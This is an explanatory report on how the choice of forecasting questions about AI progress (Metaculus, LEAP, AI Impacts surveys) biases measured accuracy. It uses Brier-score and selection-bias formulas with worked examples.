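# How the Choice of Questions Biases the Track Record of AI Forecasts

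## How AI forecasts are asked, answered and scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are statements, usually with probabilities attached, about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date and what effects they will have. Researchers measure the accuracy of these forecasts by comparing them with what happened. They can do this only for questions that someone wrote down in advance, with rules for settling them, and that events have since settled. These questions are not a random sample of what people want to know about AI, so the average error on them can differ from the average error on the questions of interest. This difference is question-selection bias. It can make forecasters appear to expect slower or faster change in AI than actually occurs, depending on which questions were written and scored.

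In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how accurate the best AI model would be on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark (a set of scored tasks for comparing AI systems) made up of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Once a date has passed, the institute can work out how far off each forecaster was, and the organisers wrote that they wanted to see what the most accurate ones believe about other topics. In a later round, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast both a near-term benchmark and the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A reader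 who knows by how much the panel missed the programming score may want to shift its longer-term forecasts to match, including any forecast of AI that transforms the world. Whether that adjustment is sound depends partly on how the programming question was chosen.

### Who asks and who answers

Scored AI forecasts come mainly from open platforms, expert surveys, and tournaments or panels that a research group commissions.

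Metaculus, the open platform most relevant to this report, is a website where thousands of volunteers forecast events in science, technology and politics. Anyone with an account can take part and propose questions, but moderators choose which proposals to publish. Forecasters choose which questions to answer and can revise their answers until a question closes. The site combines these answers into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

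*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) traces expert surveys back to 1972, when Michie polled the audience of a London lecture series about human-level machine intelligence. Later surveys mostly went to people who publish in the field. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the researchers contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive and when 32 narrower milestones would become feasible. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019. Organisers of such surveys have generally not tied payment to accuracy, and the forecasts are scored only if someone checks the milestones years later.

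Commissioned tournaments and panels recruit their forecasters and plan the scoring from the start. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on long-term dangers to humanity. Its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is the source of the programming question above. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute sends out five or six questions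 about once a month, pays people for taking part and adds prizes for accuracy.

### The forms a question takes

The simplest forecasting question has a yes-or-no answer and a deadline. An example from Metaculus is *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* FrontierMath consists of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Each forecaster gives one probability that the answer will be yes.

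The answer to Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) is a number, and forecasters give a probability distribution over possible scores. At one point the combined forecast had a median of about 66%, with a quarter of the probability below 52% and a quarter above 78.5%. Such a distribution also gives a probability for every yes-or-no question about the same quantity. This one implies at most a one in four chance that the best score would exceed 85%.

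When a question is about when something will happen, forecasters spread their probability across possible dates. In August 2020, Metaculus opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which stays open until the end of 2199 unless such a system is devised first.

The remaining form is a choice between scenarios. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a novel of Pulitzer Prize calibre and no freelance software engineer can outperform it. LEAP panelists forecast what share of the panel will pick each scenario as the best match when the organisers ask in December 2030, rather than directly estimating how likely each scenario is.

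### From a vague idea to a settled answer

"General AI" means different things to different people, so before anyone can score a forecast of it, a question writer has to turn the idea into a test with a definite answer. This step is operationalisation. A copy of the Metaculus question on a prediction-market site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the test in full. A single system must

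- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to expose the machine exchange text, images and audio with it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad academic benchmark, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt.

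The writer also required the system to be integrated enough to explain its answers or report on its progress with the car, which ruled out a bundle of specialised programs.

To resolve a question is to decide, under its rules, what the answer turned out to be. The general AI question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve a question. They resolve it as ambiguous if they cannot establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the wording does not fit them. In both cases nobody receives a score.

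A forecasting question can take time to resolve after the event it concerns. LEAP panelists gave probabilities that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for each of these seven famous mathematics problems. A "yes" requires credible reports by the institute of a solution. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably out of reach without it. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge produced the proof with AI, and software has verified each step. According to AIAIAI.FYI's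 *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. The LEAP rules require a report of a solution, not payment of the prize, so the organisers must judge whether the institute's statement is enough.

### Measuring the error

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. One question is not enough to judge calibration, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

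The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster with three invented questions, each about whether AI will reach some milestone by the end of the year:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
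|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 (happened) | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 (did not happen) | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 (happened) | 0.8² = 0.64 |

The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.64) / 3, or about 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Question C accounts for most of the error. If nobody had written it, the score would have been 0.05.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a poor score on hard questions. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.09 when *p* is 90% and 0.25 when it is 50%. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus make this point in a review of the site's AI forecasts. A Brier score therefore reflects the mix of questions as well as the forecaster's skill.

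The score also doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. A forecast of 20% for a milestone that AI reached scores 0.64, and so does a forecast of 80% for one that it missed. Comparing the average forecast with the share of milestones reached does show the direction of the error. The three forecasts in the table average 47%, but AI reached two of the three milestones, or 67%. On this tiny sample, the forecaster underestimated progress, meaning that AI advanced faster than forecast. A forecaster overestimates progress when AI advances more slowly than forecast.

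One can check a numerical forecast by seeing where the true value falls in the forecast distribution. If the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 had been 82%, it would have been in the top quarter of the distribution described above, and forecasters would have underestimated progress. A score of 40% would have been in the bottom quarter, which would mean they had overestimated it. Neither result alone would be strong evidence of bias, since half of all true values should fall in the outer quarters even for a well-calibrated forecaster. A long run of values on the same side is a warning sign. Forecasts of dates are read the other way, because an event in the early tail of the distribution means that progress was faster than forecast.

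To turn this into a score, Murphy and colleagues ask for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and penalize misses unequally. A forecaster who names 52% as the 25th percentile is saying that the true value will probably be higher. If it comes out 12 points lower, the penalty is 0.75 × 12 = 9, but if it comes out 12 points higher, the penalty is only 0.25 × 12 = 3. Metaculus instead takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster placed right around the true value, as its *Scores FAQ* explains. In their review, Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred treat the distribution as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts ("will the value be at most 50? at most 51?") and average the Brier scores. All these rules are proper, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe, but scores from different rules can't be compared directly. Metaculus also averages each score over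 the time a forecast stood, whereas a survey records a forecast at a single moment.

### Why transformative AI has no score yet

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. This definition is based on AI's effects, whereas the 2017 survey defined high-level machine intelligence by ability, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Transformative AI also differs from the Metaculus test, which a system could pass without changing the economy much.

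Transformative AI has not yet arrived, so forecasts of when it will arrive cannot be checked against an actual date. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed can be scored, but the scores do little to distinguish forecasters. If one forecaster gave transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2025 and another gave it 2%, both have excellent Brier scores, even though they may disagree by decades about when it will come. Some forecasts will never be scored. LEAP panelists estimated the probability that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture, the wheel or the Industrial Revolution, and the organisers told them in advance that they would not resolve this question because it is "inherently subjective".

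Any correction to a forecast of transformative AI must therefore rely on forecasting errors from other questions. Murphy and colleagues suggest finding the people who were most accurate over the short run and relying on them for the long run. The organisers of the 2022 tournament have a related plan. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they say that questions resolving by 2030 should show whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risks. Another method is recalibration, which adjusts new forecasts by the errors found in old ones. But Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred warn that a good record across all the AI questions on Metaculus, which range from export bans to the popularity of research fields, does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

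### Where selection enters

Between an idea about the future and a scored forecast lie four stages, and at each of them some questions or forecasts drop out.

At the writing stage, someone decides which questions are worth asking and practical to resolve. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, staff reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they judge it important enough. A question about a published benchmark score can be resolved well within that time.

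People then decide whether to answer. The yes-or-no question about FrontierMath drew 293 forecasters, while the numerical one drew only 15. Nearly four in five authors contacted for the 2017 survey did not reply. Several LEAP panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, so those forecasts leave out some of the best-informed people.

More questions drop out at the resolution stage, because ambiguous and annulled questions are not scored and those still awaiting an answer cannot be scored yet. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons from their analysis even before it could resolve, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. The accuracy report on the 2022 tournament covers 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but forecasts for later decades cannot be scored yet.

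Finally, anyone evaluating past forecasts must choose which ones to count. Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred classed Metaculus questions as being about AI if they carried at least one of four category labels. That gave them 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with a number or date as the answer. They were replying to an earlier analysis of the same platform, whose verdict was harsher and based on a smaller selection of questions.

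## Who writes AI questions and which milestones they choose

Nobody keeps a list of the AI questions that people thought of but never wrote, so evidence of how milestones become questions has to come from the platforms' rules, question writers' statements about their work, and the finished question sets. The rules and statements are direct evidence of what writers were trying to do, while the finished sets are weaker evidence because different motives could have produced the same questions.

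### From a milestone to a live question

In 2019, researchers at the AI company DeepMind published a paper that tested neural networks on school mathematics. A team that had worked on Metaculus' AI questions used the paper to write a forecasting question about whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. The team included the question in a free database of 76 questions about AI progress, and also described the mistakes it had found in earlier AI questions, including its own.

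Metaculus invited users of its separate site for AI forecasts to suggest questions. A suggestion could be brief and vague as long as the user explained why they cared about it, and staff offered to work out the details of promising ones. On the main site, a topic has to be notable, meaning it would probably interest at least some other users. Metaculus also recommends quoting predictions by public figures or institutions to show that a question is significant. These rules favour developments that people already talk about. A development that nobody foresees gets no question, whether it speeds AI up or holds it back. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere gives the example of large language models, whose rise most observers failed to predict.

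The writer must also think the outcome is uncertain. The database team considers it a mistake to choose a threshold that makes the answer obvious. For instance, asking whether world investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2021 would have been pointless, but a threshold between about $30 billion and $1 trillion might have been interesting. A yes-or-no question is most uncertain when the probability is 50%, so a writer who follows this advice will put the threshold near their own best guess. For numerical questions, Metaculus recommends a range just wide enough that the true value is very unlikely to fall outside it. In both cases, the writer makes a rough forecast before anyone else does, so sudden leaps and complete standstills that the writer finds far-fetched are less likely to get their own questions.

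Metaculus has no rule that outcomes must be near, and it lists forecasts of ten years or more among its main interests. But people who want to measure accuracy need answers reasonably soon. A tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 had time horizons of six months to a little over six years. Short horizons discourage questions about slow developments. If a change takes 20 years, very little of it may be visible after one, so a question about that year will have a nearly certain answer and look like a poor question.

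Metaculus tells writers to test a question by imagining whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened. One of its examples of a question that may fail is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, since it is unclear how to define such a goal or tell it from another. The site suggests replacing a question like this with several specific, testable ones. It also prefers numbers that a reliable public source publishes regularly. This preference and the limit of about 15 minutes on the work of resolving a question favor questions about things someone already counts.

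A precise test can still miss the idea behind it. The database team considered the question of whether a government would nationalise an AI lab by 2024. If the United States had taken over General Motors to rescue car manufacturing, the answer would have been yes, because the company had a research division for self-driving cars. Another example was a question about when AI would play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. Few researchers were trying, so the answer depended mainly on whether a well-funded team would take an interest, and much less on how hard the game was. To judge such questions the team borrowed a criterion from Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance. If *E* is the important event and *Y* means that the question's test has been met, a good question has

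P(not *Y* | not *E*) ≈ 1 and P(*Y* | *E*) ≈ 1.

In words, the test should almost never be met without the event, and almost always be met with it.

The school mathematics question came close to this standard only after the team gave it three ways to resolve "yes". A neural network could score 70% on DeepMind's problems. A council of experts could also judge it 95% likely that a competent lab would succeed if it tried, or decide that a result on another benchmark was equally impressive. The last two allow a "yes" even if labs take no interest in DeepMind's problems, but both require someone to convene the council.

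For diffuse changes, even a council may not be enough. Sempere points out that portable music players gave people a different way to hear music but did not automate concert halls. Similarly, a restaurant owner might design a new menu around what machines do well instead of automating the existing kitchen. A question about the share of labour that AI has automated needs a rule for such cases, and any rule will be open to dispute.

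The draft then goes to editors. At Metaculus, the community elects volunteer editors, who typically approve a suitable question within a week or two. Under the site's approval checklist, at least two moderators or administrators should look carefully at a controversial topic. Metaculus normally rejects questions about harmful acts unless they clearly serve the public interest, and it avoids questions that could spread dangerous information. A question about AI-assisted attacks therefore faces more obstacles than one about a test score. Sometimes the selection happens before the editors are involved. One moderator offered to write up suggestions from the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and planned to choose them by upvotes and by how easy they were to operationalise.

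A live question still has to attract forecasters. Most platforms pay them little or nothing, and Sempere argues that Metaculus' scoring encouraged people to forecast on many questions and spend little time on each. That discourages work on questions that need weeks of research. Groups of very similar questions can also struggle to attract forecasters, because Sempere says they can be dull to answer, even when the overlap would help to capture a vague idea. Surveys can avoid this problem. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, explains in their *FAQ* (2025) that a computer randomly assigns most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, so a topic's popularity made almost no difference to the response rate.

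### What the question sets contain

Open Philanthropy's 2019 tournament had 111 questions, in essentially four categories:

- economic indicators, such as the market value of certain technology companies or the weight of information technology in the S&P 500 share index;
- the number of new papers in particular subfields of machine learning;
- computing power, such as the performance per dollar of the best graphics processors (the chips that run most AI), or the total capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers;
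- the best scores on several machine-learning benchmarks.

Somebody was already measuring all four. In a 2023 review for Open Philanthropy, the analyst doubted that some of them had much to do with AI progress. The supercomputers on the list mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics processors. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The mix of categories affects the overall result because forecasters underestimated progress on the benchmarks and overestimated it on computing power and papers.

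AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2017 survey of machine-learning authors, repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions, apart from some additions and small edits to keep task descriptions accurate. Before using a question, the organisers ask test respondents to think aloud while answering, to find out how they understand it. The 2023 milestones, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, include building a payment-processing website from scratch, writing a song that listeners cannot tell from a popular musician's new one, and downloading and fine-tuning a large language model without help. Keeping the list stable lets the group measure changes of opinion and prevents the organisers from switching to whatever made headlines that year, but much of the list still reflects what seemed worth asking in 2016.

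LEAP, by contrast, keeps adding new topics. Its first three waves covered the general pace of AI progress, its use in science, and its adoption and social effects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, recent waves covered robotics, the economy, security and geopolitics, and AI research and development, and a wave in April and May 2026 covered timelines for advanced AI. Panelists have forecast the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, the share of adults who use AI daily for companionship, and the share of the country's electricity that AI will consume. A tournament built on benchmark scores would miss these slow, diffuse changes. However, checking these forecasts requires someone to collect the same statistics or repeat the same polls years later.

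A much smaller set, the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, had 11 questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. Five questions were about scores on benchmarks related to AI research and development, although Epoch AI considers the connection debatable for two of them, a set of computer-use tasks and FrontierMath. Four were about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI dropped one of these four risk categories, persuasion, during the year, which left that question without an answer. The other two questions were about the revenue of leading AI companies and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem.

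The AI Digest recruited the 421 forecasters in its survey mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The question writers and the forecasters therefore came from much the same circle. Epoch AI says the survey tracks something like an "AI 2027 worldview", named after a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very rapidly.

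### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Epoch AI cites the questions' topics as evidence for that description. The description is probably accurate, since the organisers helped with the analysis, but it is still an interpretation of the finished set rather than a record of how the 11 questions were chosen.

The organisers of other question sets have explained some of their choices. On its AI site, Metaculus asked for questions whose forecasts would be useful to organisations working on AI safety and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute names relevance to decisions as one of LEAP's three principles. It also says that panelists in one wave listed AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, and the organisers turned the most common answers into forecasting questions for the next wave. The panel's existing ideas about AI's limitations therefore shaped what it later forecast. AI Impacts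 says it keeps old questions so that results can be compared over time, but this doesn't explain why milestones such as the pop song were included in the first place.

In other cases, readers can only guess why questions were chosen. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had questions about human extinction and about catastrophes that kill a large part of humanity, but not about other permanent losses of human control over the future. When a reader asked why, someone who had not been there when the organisers set the questions guessed that extinction and catastrophe were easier to operationalise. This fits what is known about how question writers work, but it is not a first-hand account.

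A finished set of questions can also fail to serve its writer's stated aim. Metaculus wanted to help organisations concerned with AI safety, but Sempere found little in the opening questions of its AI tournament that would help anyone make a decision. They were about the number of papers on language processing up to 2030, the contribution of software and information services to the American economy, and the price of computing power. More useful ideas may have been dropped at the later steps because nobody could find a test for them, or few people may have suggested any. The finished list is consistent with either explanation.

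### Forecasting as a genre

Sempere treats this mismatch as typical of forecasting in general, which can be seen as a genre with its own conventions. Someone writes a question, others agree that it is robust enough, and forecasters assign probabilities after fairly brief research. Some parts of AI are hard to explore through questions of this kind.

Sempere argues that forecasts are valuable when they inform decisions. Someone about to found a company, for example, would benefit from knowing how often start-ups succeed, how often their friends' start-ups have succeeded, and what would have to go right in their own case. Sempere recalls that modern forecasting research began as an attempt to improve American intelligence reports, which also informed decisions. AI questions have mostly been written to build a general understanding of the field instead. Questions more useful for decisions might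 include whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or how a funder will later evaluate its own grants. Sempere concedes that these might be worse as forecasting questions, "or at least less Metaculus-like".

Question writers must do a great deal of work to turn an idea such as "human-level AI" into a definite test. Even concepts that look technical, such as computing power per dollar, are hard to define. The writer has to specify how precise each calculation must be, and how to count dollars when a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. The questions people care about most, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, would resolve too late for the answer to be useful to anyone.

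Researchers drew up a long list of AI questions for Open Philanthropy, rated each question's importance with up to three stars, and marked those suited to a forecasting tournament. They gave three stars to a question about the computing power used in the largest training run and judged it suitable. They also gave three stars to a question about how long AI would take to go from automating 15% of labour to automating 60%. The second question is far more informative about how abruptly the world might change, but they put it among those that might be unresolvable or too difficult to resolve. They admitted that the boundary between the two groups was fairly arbitrary, and that Manifold, with its looser standards, could accept more questions than Metaculus.

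Sempere presents much of this as an impression and doesn't count how many AI questions are tied to decisions. LEAP, a well-funded project that began two years later, covers a much wider range of topics while keeping definite rules. Sempere doesn't recommend giving up on forecasting, which compares fairly well with the books, reports and pundits that people would otherwise rely on. A question that informs no decision can still fairly test whether people expect AI to move too slowly or too quickly, so usefulness to decision-makers is a side issue for the track record. The genre distorts the record only if forecasters make different errors on the questions it tends to include than on those it leaves out.

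### The many versions of human-level AI

Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five operational definitions of "human-level" artificial general intelligence (AGI). There are so many because every question writer has to make a trade-off. A list of tests is easy to check, but a system might pass them all and still be unable to do an ordinary job. An economic measure captures AI's effects on the world but may lag years behind its capabilities. A third option is to have a person judge.

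The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried that third option by asking for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The question needs no definition of AGI, since Bostrom can weigh evidence that nobody thought of in 2022. But the outcome then depends on his standards and his willingness to speak. The Metaculus checklist advises against resolutions that depend on a person saying particular words, unless the terms are formal or well defined, because public figures under pressure often speak vaguely.

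Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the answers alongside forecasts for other definitions. The figures below are medians.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050; 74.8% by 2100 | 45.5% by 2050; 85% by 2100 |
| A single system passes four tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and learning a video game | 2060 | 2046 |
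| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output in one year is more than 15% above its previous record | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

The superforecasters thought it more likely that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 than that AI would be able to replace human labour by 2070. Their median date for the four tests was 2060, yet they gave explosive economic growth less than a 4% chance by 2070. Wording does not account for the whole difference. The forecasts about Bostrom and the four tests come from the tournament, where roughly 30 superforecasters answered each question, while those about labour and growth come from a later survey of 78 superforecasters, which offered no reward for accuracy. Even so, a writer who could include only one of these four questions would have strongly influenced what the tournament seemed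 to show about AGI.

Comparisons between groups are even harder to interpret. In January 2023 Samotsvety, the forecasting group to which Sempere belongs, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass, in a long and hostile conversation, for a highly capable human with access to experts. Sempere acknowledges that the group's members were also more inclined to expect rapid change, so the gap reflects differences in both the wording and the forecasters.

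### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts surveys separate the effect of a question's wording from the effect of who answers it much better, because they assign questions to respondents at random. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines AI that can do all human work in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence", taken from the 2017 survey, requires machines to outdo human workers at every task. "Full automation of labor" is reached when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

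In the October 2023 wave of the survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, researchers' answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116. A year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Yet full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts says the two questions have always "got very different answers", and it keeps both so that readers can see how much depends on the framing.

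One possible explanation is that a question about occupations makes people think of the last job to be automated. The 76-question database includes a warning about this in its discussion of how to ask about automation. A question about 100% of jobs may have a very different answer from one about 99.999%, because a few obscure trades could resist automation for uninteresting reasons. "Every task" is logically just as strict, but it may not bring such a trade to mind. An older questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), avoids the difficulty by requiring only that a high-level machine intelligence carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

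AI Impacts ran its next survey wave in December 2024, with more than a thousand researchers, and published the results in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. That is seven years later than the date the 2023 wave gave for machines that outdo people at every task, mathematics included. The two figures come from different waves, but a change of opinion would explain the gap only if forecasts had moved sharply later in 14 months. More likely, a specific and famously hard problem makes people cautious in a way that an abstract phrase like "every task" does not. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

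## How choosing the questions changes the measured error

A short formula shows how far an uneven choice of questions can shift the average error.

### The selection formula

Imagine a list of every question one might want to ask about when AI will reach some milestone, including the many that nobody writes. For each question, let *e* be the error in years, positive if the event came later than forecast and negative if it came earlier. Let *s* be the chance that someone writes the question and that it later receives a score. With a long enough list, the average error on the scored questions is close to

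Σ*se* / Σ*s* = E[*se*] / E[*s*],

where E[ ] stands for an average over the whole list. The covariance of *s* and *e* measures how far the two rise and fall together, and its definition is Cov(*s*, *e*) = E[*se*] − E[*s*]E[*e*]. Substituting this into the fraction gives

average error on scored questions = E[*e*] + Cov(*s*, *e*) / E[*s*].

E[*e*] is the average error on the whole list, which is what we want to know. The rest of the measured error is question-selection bias. This bias is zero if every question has the same chance of entering the record, or if the chances vary but are uncorrelated with the errors. Survey statisticians use the same formula for the bias that arises when some people don't reply to a questionnaire.

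Here is an invented list of 100 questions:

| | Questions on the list | Error on each | Chance of entering the record | Expected number scored | Sum of scored errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 20 | 2 years early (−2) | 50% | 10 | −20 |
| Other questions | 80 | 1 year late (+1) | 5% | 4 | +4 |
| All | 100 | 0.4 years late on average | 14% on average | 14 | −16 |

Across the whole list, events came an average of 0.4 years later than forecast, so forecasters slightly overestimated progress. On the 14 scored questions, events came an average of 1.14 years early (−16/14). In the formula, dividing the covariance of −0.216 by the average chance of 0.14 gives a bias of −1.54 years. Someone who trusted the scored record would conclude that forecasters underestimate AI progress and would correct new forecasts in the wrong direction.

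Asking more questions in the same proportions doesn't reduce the bias. If the record included all the benchmark questions and 10% of the others, it would have 28 scored questions instead of 14, but the average would still be 1.14 years early, because a benchmark question would still be ten times as likely as any other to be in the record. If writers covered half of the benchmark questions and a quarter of the others, the average error would be exactly zero, which is also wrong.

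The bias cannot be larger than the standard deviation of the errors multiplied by the standard deviation of the chances and divided by the average chance. In the example, this limit is 1.2 × 0.18 / 0.14, or 1.54 years, and the bias equals it. If forecasters made much the same error on every question, even a very lopsided set of questions would cause little bias.

Sorting the questions by kind removes the bias in this example because the benchmark questions that nobody asked have the same error as those in the record. The bias would remain if question writers had picked the benchmarks on which AI was about to surprise people.

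### Milestones that look near

Question writers who want an answer soon have to choose milestones that seem close. This choice can make forecasters appear to overestimate progress, even if their errors average zero across all milestones.

Suppose the true waiting times for all possible milestones follow a bell curve with an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 4. People's beliefs about each milestone equal the true waiting time plus a random error, which averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 4. A writer now picks a milestone that people believe to be 4 years away. It may really be that close, or it may be further off and people may have guessed too low. Since far more milestones are about 10 years away than about 4, guessing too low is a common reason for a milestone to look this close. The expected true waiting time is

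10 + [4² / (4² + 4²)] × (4 − 10) = 7 years.

The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in beliefs that comes from real differences between milestones. Here it is one half, so when the believed waiting time is 6 years below the average, the true waiting time tends to be only 3 years below it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If forecasters share the writer's belief and forecast 4 years, these milestones will arrive 3 years late on average.

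The bias depends on how much forecasters share the question writer's errors. If they form their beliefs independently, with errors of the same size, their forecasts for the chosen milestones will average 7 years and show no bias. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the writer's, the forecasts will average 5.5 years, and the milestones will arrive 1.5 years later than forecast, on average. Writers and forecasters probably share some errors because they read the same papers and news. In the AI Digest survey, they also came from much the same circle.

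The effect reverses for milestones that look remote. A milestone that people believe is 16 years away will take 13 on average, so a writer who collects famously hard problems will build a record in which forecasters seem to underestimate progress. A question set that mixes milestones that look close with ones that look remote can show either error or neither.

All this assumes that forecasters report their raw impressions. A forecaster who knew the average waiting time and the size of the usual error would forecast 7 years for a milestone that looks 4 years away. Such forecasts would be right on average, no matter how many of these milestones the question writer picked.

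### When a calibrated forecaster stays calibrated

More generally, a forecaster who makes full use of what they know will be calibrated on the chosen questions if the question writer chooses them using only information the forecaster also has, perhaps with some random picking. Making full use of what they know means that, among all events about which the forecaster has the same information, the share that happen equals the probability they state.

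The proof takes a few lines. Let *I* be everything the forecaster knows about a question, let *Y* mean that the event happens, and let *S* mean that the writer chooses the question. The forecast is *p* = P(*Y* | *I*). Since the choice depends only on *I* and on chance, learning that the writer chose the question adds nothing to what the forecaster knows. Therefore

P(*Y* | *I*, *S*) = P(*Y* | *I*) = *p*.

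Averaging over all the chosen questions on which the forecaster said 70% gives 70%, and likewise for every other probability.

If writers choose questions using only public information, their choice won't make an ideal forecaster look biased, even if they ask only about benchmarks or only about events that look close. So if forecasters keep underestimating progress on a large set of benchmark questions chosen this way, they are probably biased about benchmarks, though they may not have the same bias on other topics.

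The condition is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 200 questions, 100 about benchmarks and 100 about how widely people use AI. Ninety of the benchmark events happen, and 50 of the others. That makes 140 of 200, or 70%, so the forecaster is well calibrated on the full set. But the forecaster knew which questions were about benchmarks and didn't use that information. They underestimated progress by 20 percentage points on the benchmark questions and overestimated it by 20 on the others. The two errors cancel out in a set with equal numbers of both, but the forecaster looks consistently biased if all the questions come from one topic.

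Selecting questions by their outcomes makes even an ideal forecaster look biased. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, demonstrates this with supermarket sales. In the example, daily sales forecasts are correct on average at every level, so items forecast to sell five do sell five on average. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so those forecasts all seem too high. The forecasts for the day's best sellers tend to seem too low. This apparent bias comes entirely from grouping items by their actual sales, and grouping them by forecast removes it.

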